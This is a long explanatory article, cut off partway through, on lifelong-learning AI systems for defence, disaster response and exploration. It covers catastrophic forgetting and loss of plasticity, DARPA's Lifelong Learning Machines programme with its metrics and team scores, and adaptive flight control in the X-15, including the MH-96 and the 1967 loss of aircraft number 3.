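# Lifelong-learning AI agents in defence, disaster response and exploration: operational lifespan, human reprogramming and oversight

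## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

Lifelong learning, or continual learning, is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to learn new tasks or adapt to new conditions one after another while keeping what it learned before. Researchers and armed forces have proposed it for drones, aircraft, disaster robots and spacecraft, which may have to work for years in conditions their designers could only partly foresee. Proponents hope that a machine that keeps learning after delivery will stay useful longer and need reprogramming less often.

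Most AI systems do not learn this way. Engineers train a model, usually a neural network, by adjusting its weights (the numbers, often many millions, that the model uses to turn an input into an output) until it does well on a large set of examples. They then stop adjusting the weights, test the model and install it. Siegelmann (2022) writes in *Lifelong Learning AI via neuro inspired solutions* that "once fielded, the AI is frozen". Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that when a model does not suit its surroundings, human experts have to build a new one from new data.

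Meanwhile, the system's surroundings keep changing. A camera above a harbour might run automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data. *Lifelong learning machines*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, points out that a ship's appearance depends on the weather, the light and the ship's angle to the camera. Over time, salt clouds the lens, or someone fits a newer camera. Opponents who want to avoid detection will repaint their boats, and Lange, in *Robustness of artificial intelligence in the face of novelty*, rates such deliberate change as worse than ordinary change. These are all cases of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those it now meets. Collecting more examples before deployment helps, but Dupoux and colleagues argue that it cannot close the gap, because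 real conditions always include rare cases missing from the dataset and keep changing after the dataset is complete.

### Four ways to change a system in service

Reprogramming is any change people make to a deployed system's code, parameters or model. For machine-learning systems, this is mostly human-run retraining, in which people collect new data, train a new model, test it and send it to the deployed system. An email provider does this when its engineers train a new filter on the junk mail users reported last month and install it on the company's servers.

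*Physical AI* (2026) describes the full update cycle for robots. A log records each episode's model version, instruction, sensor state, command and outcome, and any moment when a person took over. Engineers search the logs for gaps in what the robot can do, collect more data to fill those gaps and update the model offline. They then test it on old and new tasks and against safety constraints. They release it only if it passes criteria set in advance. Conventional networks have to be retrained on all the data, old and new, which *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (Parisi, Kemker and colleagues, 2018) calls very inefficient and too slow for learning in real time.

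In bounded adaptation, the system adjusts a few of its own parameters within limits that its designers fixed. For example, while a car engine runs, its controller measures the oxygen left in the exhaust and trims the fuel up or down. If the correction reaches the permitted limit, a warning light comes on. Control engineers call the general method adaptive control. They work out the rule for choosing actions mathematically beforehand, and the running system estimates only some of the numbers in it. This limits the changes the system can handle. *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (2022) describes the reach of self-adaptive systems as "bounded to anticipated changes".

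In on-board learning, the deployed system changes its own learned model during use, and no person approves each change. For example, a phone keyboard can update its word-prediction model on the phone itself, using its owner's typing. A single setting can separate this kind of learning from one that requires human approval. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a design by US Navy engineers for an image classifier with two sets of weights, one stable and one that keeps training. The newer weights replace the stable ones only if they meet safety and performance standards and the stable ones either fall short of those standards or, where the operator has asked for the best available performance, perform worse. A setting determines whether a human supervisor must also approve the swap, and when it is off, the same software does on-board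 learning.

A system with memory-based learning changes its behaviour through stored notes, skills or tools while its weights stay fixed. For example, when a user tells a chat assistant that she is vegetarian, the software saves a note and adds it to her later requests, so the recipes it gives her contain no meat. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes memory one of the three main parts of a lifelong-learning agent. *Learning to Live* (2026) proposes long-term memory for robots in everyday human surroundings, but warns that a robot that stored every observation would fill its memory with redundant material. People can read and delete a note, which is much harder to do with a change spread across the weights. However, an inspector who compared only the weights before and after would miss the change in behaviour.

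### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Continuing to train a neural network leads to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills as the network learns new ones. The same weights serve many skills, so an adjustment that improves the recognition of ships in winter fog can worsen it in summer glare. According to Parisi and colleagues, performance typically drops abruptly, and in the worst case the new knowledge completely overwrites the old.

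Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which a network becomes less and less able to learn anything new after long training. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) studied this on sequences of thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reports that the loss can be severe.

Zheng and colleagues treat forgetting and loss of plasticity as opposite extremes. A system that hardly changes keeps its skills but cannot adapt, while one that changes readily can adapt but may lose the skills it had. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma. The two failures seem partly separate, though, because *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a change to the network that eased loss of plasticity without solving forgetting. Forgetting can follow the first update, whereas loss of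 plasticity builds up over many updates. This matters for service life because a trial of a few weeks could miss loss of plasticity altogether.

### What the advocates expect

In *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Sur, Faber and colleagues (2022) expect lifelong learners to better withstand model obsolescence, the decline of software as its data and tasks change. They add that machines designed around lifelong learning "will ultimately decrease system downtime and reduce the overhead of model re-training". Brna, Brown and colleagues (2020) make a stronger claim in *Uncertainty-based Modulation for Lifelong Learning*, that continual learning "will obviate the need for expensive data collection, labeling, and re-training". Johns Hopkins APL's *Lifelong Learning Research* describes only new capabilities "without extensive retraining", so some retraining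 may still be needed.

Brna and colleagues also expect lifelong learning to make autonomous systems more robust and safer, because a system could learn to perform well in situations new to it. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, has backed the idea in its Lifelong Learning Machines programme and again in Learning Introspective Control. The latter aims to let military machines change their control laws (the rules that turn sensor readings into commands) after unexpected events. In Overt Defense's *DARPA LINC Program Enabling Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021), the programme's manager, John-Francis Mergen, gives the example of equipment that is added to or modified after delivery, which changes its safe operating limits in ways the original designers probably could not have anticipated.

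These claims are forecasts from paper introductions and programme announcements, and they include no figures for months of service gained or staff hours saved.

Armed forces would also need systems that can learn under poor conditions. In operations that span land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, the mix of capabilities changes quickly, opponents adapt, and data and time are scarce. Defence researchers concluded in 2022 that AI systems for such operations should be able to learn in the field from whatever data are available, with limited human oversight and little or no ground truth. They considered this harder for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, because one bad decision leads to others and makes new tasks harder to learn during an operation.

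### Learning without the right answers

Ground truth is the correct answer for each case, established independently of the system. In the harbour it might be a patrol's report that the object on the screen was a fishing boat. Engineers who retrain a model normally have such answers because people have labelled the data. They can then measure the error rate before and after the change by testing the model on labelled examples kept out of the training. In the field, images arrive without labels. The software can use its own guesses as labels, but where a guess is wrong it then trains on the mistake. Goodman and colleagues name this risk and say that their monitor cannot measure accuracy on live data. It relies on substitutes, such as the gap between the classifier's two highest scores. A classifier can be confident and wrong, so an update that raises its confidence may not improve its accuracy.

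Better software cannot always make up for the missing labels. Jhawar and Wang (2026) show why in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, using a small mathematical model that applies easily to the harbour. Suppose the software gives every object a single score. Boats and buoys are equally common, and their scores centre on +μ and −μ respectively, with the same random spread σ, so the best dividing line is at zero. One week the average score rises from zero to m, which is smaller than μ.

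If haze on the lens has raised every score by m, the dividing line should also move up to m. If the lens is clean but boats have become more common and now make up a share (1 + m/μ)/2 of all objects, the average rises to the same m, but the line should move down, because an object with a middling score is now more likely to be a boat. Moving the line up would then make the classifier worse than leaving it alone. The average cannot distinguish the two cases, however many images the software collects, but inspecting a sample of the objects could.

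Jhawar and Wang prove a general version. If two equally likely situations produce identical evidence but call for different actions, any rule that relies on that evidence will choose wrongly at least half the time on average. Richer evidence can sometimes distinguish the situations, so the result doesn't prove that learning without labels must fail. For example, the full spread of scores may differ between a hazy week and a busy one. Even when the haze is real, adapting to it can increase errors, because the software has to estimate the drift from n images and the estimate is noisy. If the drift is below roughly √(μ² + σ²)/√n, the old dividing line gives fewer errors. With μ = 2, σ = 1 and 100 images, that limit is about 0.22.

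Statisticians can estimate a model's accuracy without new labels, but each method assumes something about what changed. Importance weighting, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new data. This works only if a given appearance still means what it used to mean, which is no longer true when an opponent disguises a patrol boat as a trawler. According to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), estimating accuracy on the new data is impossible without an assumption about the nature of the shift. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) warns that settings that suit a model at first may ruin it if adaptation continues for longer.

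Two kinds of check are separate from the learning process. Verification and validation means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. Engineers usually do this before release, on a version that then stays fixed, but a system that keeps changing soon differs from the version they checked. Run-time assurance works during operation, using a simple, separately verified monitor that takes over when a complex controller nears an unsafe state. Such a monitor might keep a drone from hitting the ground, but it does not detect whether the drone's software has become better or worse at recognising boats.

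### What "longer" and "less" would have to mean

Operational lifespan is how long a system performs its task to the required standard, not how long its hardware survives. If the harbour camera runs for ten years but its recognition rate drops below the required level after three, its operational lifespan is three years. Learning might extend that to six years without making the camera itself last longer. A dead battery might also end the operational lifespan while the software is still improving. Measuring the lifespan requires a written standard and repeated tests against ground truth, so the lack of labels that hampers learning also hampers measurement. Without these tests, a decline in performance can go unnoticed and the lifespan can be overestimated.

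"Reduced reprogramming" covers two quantities, the number of human interventions and the hours of labour each takes. Suppose engineers retrain the harbour software four times a year, at 200 hours a time, for a total of 800 hours. On-board learning removes the need for this retraining, but a reviewer now spends 20 hours a week checking how the software has changed. That comes to 1,040 hours a year, 240 more than the retraining took.

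Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) reports a company's claim that factory workers, rather than specialist programmers, can show its robots a task and correct them on the spot. If so, each correction should take less skilled labour, but the number of corrections could well rise, and the article gives no hours for either.

The research field's metrics measure learning, and do not count staff hours or the months for which a fielded machine met its users' standard. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) defines lifelong learning over a system's "operational lifetime". The system must learn continuously, carry skills over between tasks while adapting to change, and keep going for an arbitrarily long life on limited resources. The paper uses several metrics because a system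 can meet one of these conditions and miss another.

The time a system stays within its performance standard, the survival of its hardware, the number of human interventions and the hours each one takes need separate figures, because a gain in one may not bring a gain in another. For example, a large staff that retrains a model every week may keep it within its standard for years, which gives it a long operational lifespan but saves no labour. It also matters whether a figure comes from a proposal, a simulation or trial, or actual service.

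The same four questions apply to an aircraft, a mine-hunting drone and a language-model agent. What changes after deployment? Who or what makes the change? How much does the change extend service life or reduce human labour? How does anyone check the system once it has changed?

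## DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme

In March 2017 DARPA announced Lifelong Learning Machines, or L2M, a four-year programme to build AI that keeps learning while it works. According to DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), the systems were to become better and more reliable through use, but stay within "a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override". Hava Siegelmann, then the programme's manager, thought retraining a system for every new kind of situation would not scale. DARPA's example of the alternative was a driverless car that learns from its own accidents and blind spots.

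DARPA split the work into two technical areas. In the first, teams developed complete learning systems and their components, along with ways to monitor a system, limit how far it could adapt and intervene when necessary. In the second, researchers studied how animals learn and looked for mechanisms that software could copy. By early 2019 DARPA was funding 30 groups. DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) describes a robotic limb with artificial tendons, built by researchers at the University of Southern California. After five minutes of random movement, the limb had enough data on its own structure to learn a walking task, and it could recover when something upset its balance.

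The second phase, under way by 2021, concentrated on complete systems. DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), the agenda and slides of a workshop, lists the phase's goals as continuous learning, transferability and "mission life sustainability". In his slides for the workshop, Aswin Raghavan of SRI International, one of the participating laboratories, gave the life of an F-16 airframe as 8,000 hours, but for a machine-learning system he put only question marks and the word "unpredictable". None of the teams' published scores gives a figure for service life, although "mission life sustainability" sounds like a promise of one. The evaluators' nearest equivalent was scalability, the ability to keep learning on limited resources, which they measured by comparing each system with one trained on a single task.

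HRL Laboratories, a Californian research company, argued against human-run retraining at the same workshop. It said a fleet of cars would wait several weeks for a software update after a surprising event, and called this delay unacceptable. On-board learning would remove the delay, but also the engineers' test of the updated model, unless someone found another way to test it.

### How the systems kept old skills

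In replay, the software mixes old training examples with new ones, so that each adjustment of the weights accounts for both. If there is no room to store the old examples, another network can learn to generate imitations of them.

HRL tested replay on six Atari video games. A memory network learned the games one after another by predicting the next frame. According to Pilly (2019), in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, its prediction error on old games rose by less than 2% with replay and by 134% without it. Pilly presented this result among slides about self-driving cars, but the test involved no driving. It measured only frame prediction, and a system that drives must also choose good actions. The network without replay seems to have had no other protection against forgetting, so the comparison cannot show whether replay works better than other methods.

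Engineers can also protect the weights that matter most to old skills. After the system has learned task A, the software estimates each weight's importance to that task. While the system learns task B, the software then minimises

error on B + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ is the current value of weight i, wᵢ* is its value after task A, Fᵢ is its importance and λ is the stiffness of the protection. Suppose λ is 1 and training would move two weights by 0.5 each. If the first has an importance of 8, moving it adds a penalty of 2. If the second has an importance of 0.04, the penalty is only 0.01. Training therefore makes most of its changes to weights that task A hardly uses. HRL's driving system used a variant of this method.

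A modular network gives each task some parts of its own. The University of Pennsylvania's team used factorised models, in which all tasks share a library of components and each task has its own settings for combining them. In the simplest version, the weights for task t are L × sₜ, where L is the library and sₜ is the task's list of settings. With a library of ten components, a new task may need only ten new numbers, and the settings for old tasks don't change. However, the system has to identify the task before it can choose the right settings.

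SRI's agent for StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, combined replay with a cycle of waking and sleeping. It played six short versions of the game, in which it gathered minerals or fought groups of enemies. Sur and colleagues describe the cycle as follows:

1. A "wake policy" starts learning the current task by ordinary reinforcement learning. At first it takes more than 80% of its actions on the advice of a "sleep policy", which holds the skills from earlier tasks. This share falls below 20% by the middle of the learning period.
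2. The agent records what it observed, which actions the wake policy favoured and what rewards followed.
3. When the agent goes to sleep, a generator network produces imitations of situations from earlier tasks. The existing sleep policy labels each one with the action it would take.
4. The software mixes these imitations with the new recordings and trains the sleep policy to reproduce the actions in both. It trains the generator at the same time, so that the next sleep can include the latest task.

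The agent normally slept on a fixed schedule, twice every 2 million steps of play. SRI also tried a statistical detector that triggered sleep when the observations changed, since an agent in the field would not be told when one task ended and another began.

### The five metrics

Baker and colleagues evaluated the systems by alternating learning blocks with evaluation blocks. A system trained on one task in each learning block, and they then froze its weights and tested it on every task in each evaluation block. In the formulas below, P(n, t) is the score on task t after learning block n.

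Performance maintenance measures forgetting. For each task t, it is the average of P(n, t) − P(m, t), where m is the block in which the system last trained on t and n is each later block spent on something else. If a system scores 80 on boats right after training on them, 76 after then learning buoys and 75 after then learning birds, the differences are −4 and −5, so its performance maintenance on boats is −4.5. The evaluators then average over all tasks. A score of zero means no forgetting, and a positive score means that old skills improved.

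Forward transfer measures how much learning one task helps with another that the system has not yet trained on. For such a task t, it is P(n, t) / P(n − 1, t). If a system scores 20 on riding a motorcycle before it learns to drive a car and 30 afterwards, forward transfer is 30/20 = 1.5. Backward transfer is the same ratio for a task that the system already knows. If learning to ride the motorcycle then raises the car score from 80 to 84, backward transfer is 84/80 = 1.05.

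Both ratios are misleading when the starting score is very low. A rise from 1 to 10 gives a transfer score of 10, although the system is still bad at the task. Baker and colleagues therefore defined an alternative, (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the later score and b the earlier one. It gives 0.2 for the motorcycle and 0.82 for the rise from 1 to 10. They reported the plain ratios anyway, because these are easier to interpret.

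Relative performance compares the system with a single-task expert, a copy of the system that trains on only one task. It is the sum of the system's scores while learning that task divided by the sum of the expert's scores over the same amount of training. If the system scores 40, 60 and 80 in three sessions and the expert scores 30, 50 and 70, relative performance is 180/150 = 1.2.

Sample efficiency multiplies two ratios:

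(system's peak score / expert's peak score) × (expert's experience to reach its peak / system's experience to reach its peak)

If the system peaks at 80 after 200 practice runs and the expert peaks at 100 after 500, the system's sample efficiency is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. That is twice the expert's rating even though the system's best performance is a fifth lower, so a user who needs a fixed standard of performance would have to check the peak scores separately.

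The evaluators also tried to measure how quickly a system recovers after a change, and whether it recovers faster with experience. Of all the programme's measures, this one comes closest to what the operator of an ageing system would want to know, but the evaluators dropped it because the scores were too noisy and some systems never recovered enough to measure.

### What the teams scored

Five teams each built a complete system for a different simulated environment. The table gives average scores from Baker and colleagues for one late version of each system, trained on each task variant in a single block.

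| Team | Simulated environment | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for lifelong learning | | above 0 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |
| University of Pennsylvania | Household robot searching for objects (AI Habitat) | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne | Drone classifying vehicles and traffic signs (AirSim) | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
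| HRL | Car and motorcycle in traffic (CARLA) | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Argonne National Laboratory | Open-world exploration (L2Explorer) | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI | StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

The teams cannot be ranked from these rows, because their tasks and experts differed. Results also varied a lot around the averages. Pennsylvania's average score for performance maintenance was 4.4, with a standard deviation of 11.3, so the system forgot a good deal in some runs.

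Baker and colleagues give two totals for the thresholds met across all the versions tested, 52 of 90 and 45 of 85, both a little over half. Forward transfer met its threshold in 13 of 18 configurations, and performance maintenance in only 3. The maintenance test was severe, since any forgetting counted as a failure, and HRL's −0.24 is a very small loss. Still, after four years of work on forgetting, most of the systems were better at applying earlier learning to new tasks than at fully maintaining their performance on old ones.

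Pennsylvania's household robot made the clearest progress. An early version, which rewarded the robot for curiosity, scored −60.1 for performance maintenance. The team switched to factorised models and reached −14.0, then tuned the design to get the 4.4 in the table. The final system still performed worse and learned less efficiently than single-task experts, which the team blamed on the difficulty of its realistic environment.

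HRL's results show that stronger protection does not always improve memory. In tests where each driving task recurred several times for short periods, the team cut the stiffness of the system's weight protection to a tenth. Performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26 over 15 matched runs, although the gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). HRL had predicted the improvement, reasoning that strong protection was preserving half-learned skills. But sample efficiency fell by about half, so the best setting depends on how often tasks recur, which the designers of a fielded system would have to guess.

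HRL's headline figures are hard to reconcile. A relative performance of 2.49 means the system scored about two and a half times as much as single-task experts during training. *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) reports a gain over these experts of only about 25%, with learning about 7.5 times as efficient. HRL ran a further evaluation near the end of the project, which may explain part of the difference.

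SRI tested the wake-sleep cycle most directly by also running its StarCraft learner without sleep. After training on all six tasks, the version that slept earned 80% of the single-task experts' reward, against 64% for the version that did not. When the agent alternated between two tasks, the version without sleep did better, with 90% against 82%. Sleep seems to help most when there is more to remember. A phase of waking and sleeping took about 9 hours of computing, compared with 3.5 hours without sleep.

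Another of SRI's tests shows why a forgetting score needs to be read with other scores, since an agent that learns less also has less to forget. The team compressed the agent's stored observations to a twenty-fourth of their size so it could keep more of them. Forgetting almost disappeared, with performance maintenance at −0.15 over the six tasks, but the final reward dropped to 56% of the experts'.

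### A drone and a recycling sorter

Teledyne's approach is relevant to learning without ground truth. *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated drone that had trained on ground-level images of vehicles. The drone recognises a sedan with little uncertainty when hovering low, and keeps that label as it climbs and the car's appearance changes. When its uncertainty becomes moderate, it adjusts its weights to include the new view. When its uncertainty is high, it leaves its existing knowledge unchanged and creates a new category from a single example.

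The method assumes that the object below is still the same car. That is reasonable for a few seconds of climbing, but a wrong first label would carry over to every later view. In Teledyne's test, the drone's accuracy on a type of object it had discovered for itself rose from 0% to 42%, while its accuracy on three earlier tasks stayed between 92% and 98%. The drone did not need a labelled training set, but it gave each new object a separate label and treated them as one class only after a human operator supplied a common name.

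Teledyne also put its learning algorithm into a machine that sorts recyclable waste on a conveyor belt. The existing classifier, a standard neural network called DenseNet, had been about 92% accurate on 10 classes of object. With 27 classes, it was 64.0% accurate, compared with 88.1% for Teledyne's replacement.

This is a large gain on a practical problem but weak evidence for lifelong learning. Teledyne trained both classifiers on all 27 classes before comparing them, so the test shows which one handles many classes better. It does not show whether the machine could learn a new class during a shift and still recognise the old ones, or how long it would stay accurate as packaging changed. Teledyne adds that users can introduce new classes on demand, which might well save engineers work, but it gives no figures for how long this takes. Teledyne also ran the comparison itself, on a product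 it was developing.

Another Teledyne experiment tested a way to check a system in the field. The team trained its algorithm on the internal activity of an existing image classifier and used it to predict, without ground truth, whether the classifier would be right about new images. The predictions were about 80% accurate. That figure means little without the classifier's own success rate, because if the classifier was right 80% of the time, always predicting success would be just as accurate. The experiments ended early, so the team had no chance to improve on the result.

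### Loss of plasticity in longer runs

The L2M evaluations were too short to reveal much about loss of plasticity. In HRL's driving test, a "lifetime" was six learning blocks, one for each of three tasks in two kinds of weather, or eighteen shorter blocks when the tasks recurred. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, an early version of work that Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, used far longer sequences of tasks. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two classes of photograph. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a simple linear model.

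The researchers drew all the tasks from the same collection, so the later ones were no harder; the network had become worse at learning. The problem appeared in many network designs and with several training methods. Keeping the weights small and adding a little random noise to them helped considerably. The researchers also proposed continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units during training so that some are always fresh. In their tests, this seemed to preserve the ability to learn for as long as they ran it.

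Resetting units does not by itself protect old skills, and no L2M evaluation tested both memory and the ability to learn over thousands of tasks.

### From simulated lifetimes to service

Reinforcement learning depends on a reward, which the simulators supplied. Every 50 milliseconds, HRL's simulated vehicle received a score that rose with progress towards its destination and fell with any collision. SRI's agent earned points for collecting minerals and defeating enemies. A harbour camera gets no such score when it labels a fishing boat correctly. In the simulator, a crash only ended the attempt. A real vehicle can measure its progress along a road, but it cannot crash hundreds of times to learn about collisions.

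The evaluators also chose the tasks and shuffled their order, which guards against a lucky sequence. Each task came from a short list and stayed the same throughout its block, whereas fielded systems face gradual changes and several changes at once. SRI did not tell its agent when the task changed, but HRL's system diagram includes a task identifier among the controller's inputs.

After each block, the evaluators froze the system and tested it on every task, old and new, which they could do because they had all the tasks to hand. A crew at sea could not easily recreate last winter's fog to check whether the software still worked in it. Testing the same way in service requires someone to keep a library of labelled examples, test the system on them after each change and have the authority to restore the earlier version.

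The evaluators chose not to score how much computing each system used. SRI's 9-hour phases ran eight copies of the game at once, but a drone learning in the real world has only one environment to practise in. Argonne's team paid more attention to small machines and designed a component, modelled on insect brains, for learning to identify radio signals. It would need only about 2,000 to 5,000 transistors.

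The promise of limits that the system cannot override is the hardest to check against the results, because none of the five metrics measures safety. HRL built protections into its driving system, including reflexes and "instincts" that it prepared before deployment and that could override the main controller in danger. But unlike the monitor in run-time assurance, HRL's instincts were themselves produced by machine learning. HRL's workshop slides list a separate measure for adapting safely, but it is not among the programme's common scores.

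In simulation, several systems learned a handful of related tasks in sequence, used earlier tasks to get a head start on later ones, and forgot far less than early versions had. The simulations don't show whether this would extend a machine's operational lifespan, because no team ran a system until it fell below a required standard or compared it over the same period with one that engineers retrained.

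### After the programme

Teledyne's contract ended in March 2022 and HRL's in May. DARPA's *L2M* now lists the programme as complete and names no fielded system. In 2021 DARPA also started Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning, a smaller effort in which agents learn different tasks separately and share what they learn with each other.

Teledyne gives the most detailed account of what happened to the technology. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues rate each use on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in operation. They rate the recycling sorter at 6 to 7 and the move of the algorithm into Astrocyte, Teledyne's own vision software, at 7. They rate work for other government programmes, some of it on automatic target recognition in radar images, at 4 to 6. These are the company's ratings of its own work, and the list includes no system in military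 service.

The other teams' work was further from practical use. At the 2021 workshop, SRI was still looking for partners in intelligence, surveillance and command, and planned to move from StarCraft to a military simulator. Teledyne was testing its object-recognition software on the SkyRaider, a small drone made by another part of the company. That would at least have moved its work beyond simulation.

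## Adaptive flight control, from the X-15 to the X-62A

Aircraft have the longest record of any machines that retune themselves in use. A flight-control computer multiplies an error by a number called the gain to set how far a control surface moves. Control surfaces turn an aircraft much harder in fast, dense air than in thin air, so a gain that works at low altitude may do very little near the edge of space. Engineers usually calculate a table of gains for different speeds and heights before the aircraft flies, but in the 1950s they began to look for a way to let the aircraft find its own. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), US Air Force studies in 1956 showed that this was possible in theory, and test flights on F-94 and F-101 jets followed.

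### Following a reference model

In model-reference adaptive control, designers write down how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. The computer runs this reference model during the flight, compares it with the real aircraft and changes a gain to shrink the difference. The simplest update law is

change in gain at each step = −γ × e × r

where e is the aircraft's roll rate minus the model's, r is the stick input and γ sets the speed of adaptation. Control engineers know this kind of law as the MIT rule, which Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, lists among the early schemes for self-adjustment.

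Suppose the surface moves by the gain times r, and each degree of movement produces 2 degrees per second of roll. When r is 1, the model's roll rate is 10 degrees per second, which the aircraft matches with a gain of 5. The aircraft then climbs into thinner air, where each degree of movement produces only 1 degree per second. Its roll rate drops to 5, so e is −5. The controller raises the gain in response, without measuring the air or looking up a table. If γ is 0.1, the gain rises to 5.5, then to 5.95, and approaches 10, where the aircraft matches the model again.

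The law fails when the surface reaches its limit. Suppose the surface can move only 8 degrees. In the thin air the aircraft can roll at no more than 8 degrees per second, and the error stays at −2 however high the gain rises. The law keeps adding 0.2 at every step. Sixty steps after the surface reaches its limit, the gain has risen from 8 to 20. When the aircraft descends into dense air, where the right gain is 5, a small stick movement produces four times the intended roll. In a real aircraft, where the computer also feeds the measured motion back to the surfaces, a gain this high can cause a violent oscillation.

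The mathematics of stability shows where the trouble comes from. Let θ be the gain and θ* the unknown correct gain, and suppose the error follows

de/dt = −ae + b(θ − θ*)r

where b is the effectiveness of the surface and a, a positive number, is the rate at which errors die away. If the gain follows dθ/dt = −γer, consider the quantity V = e²/2 + b(θ − θ*)²/(2γ), which grows when either the error or the gain is far from where it should be. Working out its rate of change gives dV/dt = −ae². V can never increase, so neither the error nor the gain can run away. Control theorists call V a Lyapunov function. However, the proof assumes that the surface goes where the computer sends it. At the stop, dV/dt gains an extra term, b × e × (actual surface angle − commanded angle). When the aircraft is rolling too slowly, both e and the shortfall are negative, so the term is positive and V can grow.

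### The MH-96

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It reached 6.7 times the speed of sound on one flight and an altitude of 354,200 feet on another. An average flight lasted about 12 minutes and ended in a glide to the runway. Two of the three X-15s had fixed-gain control systems. The third had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, which first flew in December 1961.

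The MH-96 had a reference model but did not set its gains by the MIT rule. Its designers relied on the fact that a feedback loop with a very high gain follows its model closely without knowing much about the aircraft. In the simplest case, the aircraft achieves a fraction Kb/(1 + Kb) of the response the model asks for, where K is the gain and b the effectiveness of the surfaces. If Kb is 4, that is 80%, and if Kb is 19, it is 95%. Too high a gain makes the loop oscillate, so the best gain is just below that point. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how the MH-96's gain changer looked for it:

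1. A filter picked out the part of the control signal that oscillated at the frequency where instability would begin.
2. A circuit turned this oscillation into a steady voltage proportional to its size.
3. The gain changer compared the voltage with a fixed reference.
4. If the oscillation was smaller than the reference, motors raised the gain. If it was larger, they lowered it.

This is bounded adaptation. The system adjusted one gain each for pitch, roll and yaw, between a minimum and a maximum set by its designers, and retained nothing for the next flight.

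The X-15's adaptive control system worked well on most flights. Over 65 flights, it gave the pilot nearly the same response at almost every speed and height, even when an experimental coating made one half of the tail an inch thicker than the other. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers altered the aerodynamics so much that no pilot could have managed without it. Its clearest advantage was on re-entry, when it damped out swings before the aircraft reached thicker air. The fixed-gain aircraft was often still swinging when it entered the dangerous part of the descent. In most other phases of flight, pilots gave the two systems similar ratings. Thompson and Welsh, both at NASA, concluded that adaptive systems offered no substantial improvement in handling overall.

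How much engineering work the MH-96 saved is harder to judge. It needed no table of gains and no accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics. But its high gains could shake the tail at its natural frequency, and the filter that prevented this delayed the control signals and caused new oscillations. Engineers had to redesign the filter and lower the whole range of gains. NASA lists the additional design analysis among the system's disadvantages but doesn't give the hours of work saved or added.

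Adaptation also hid faults. Two lasting failures affected the system's performance over the 65 flights, and the pilot noticed only one. Technicians on the ground found eight more failed components that had not affected performance in the air because duplicate channels and the adaptive gain compensated for them. An aircraft that compensates for wear this way meets its performance standard for longer, but its pilot gets less warning before it can no longer compensate.

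The danger of saturation was apparent before the accident. In the X-15, the same two tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. On two flights, pitch commands used up all the available movement and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The gain changer made this worse. When a large, slow signal pushed the electronics to their limit, it masked the small oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to detect, so the circuit raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

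### The loss of X-15 number 3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael J. Adams took X-15 number 3 on a flight to about 250,000 feet with a full schedule of experiments. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

The B-52 released Adams at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft for 2 minutes and 46 seconds. Lights warned him that the flight-data computer and instruments had malfunctioned. He rocked the wings as planned but went beyond the specified angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers.

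The noise also disturbed the MH-96. Thompson and Welsh found that the noise repeatedly drove the gains too low and slowed their recovery. The gain level also determined when the MH-96 switched on the small rockets that steered the aircraft above the atmosphere, which probably explains why Barshi and colleagues describe these rockets as intermittent. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted.

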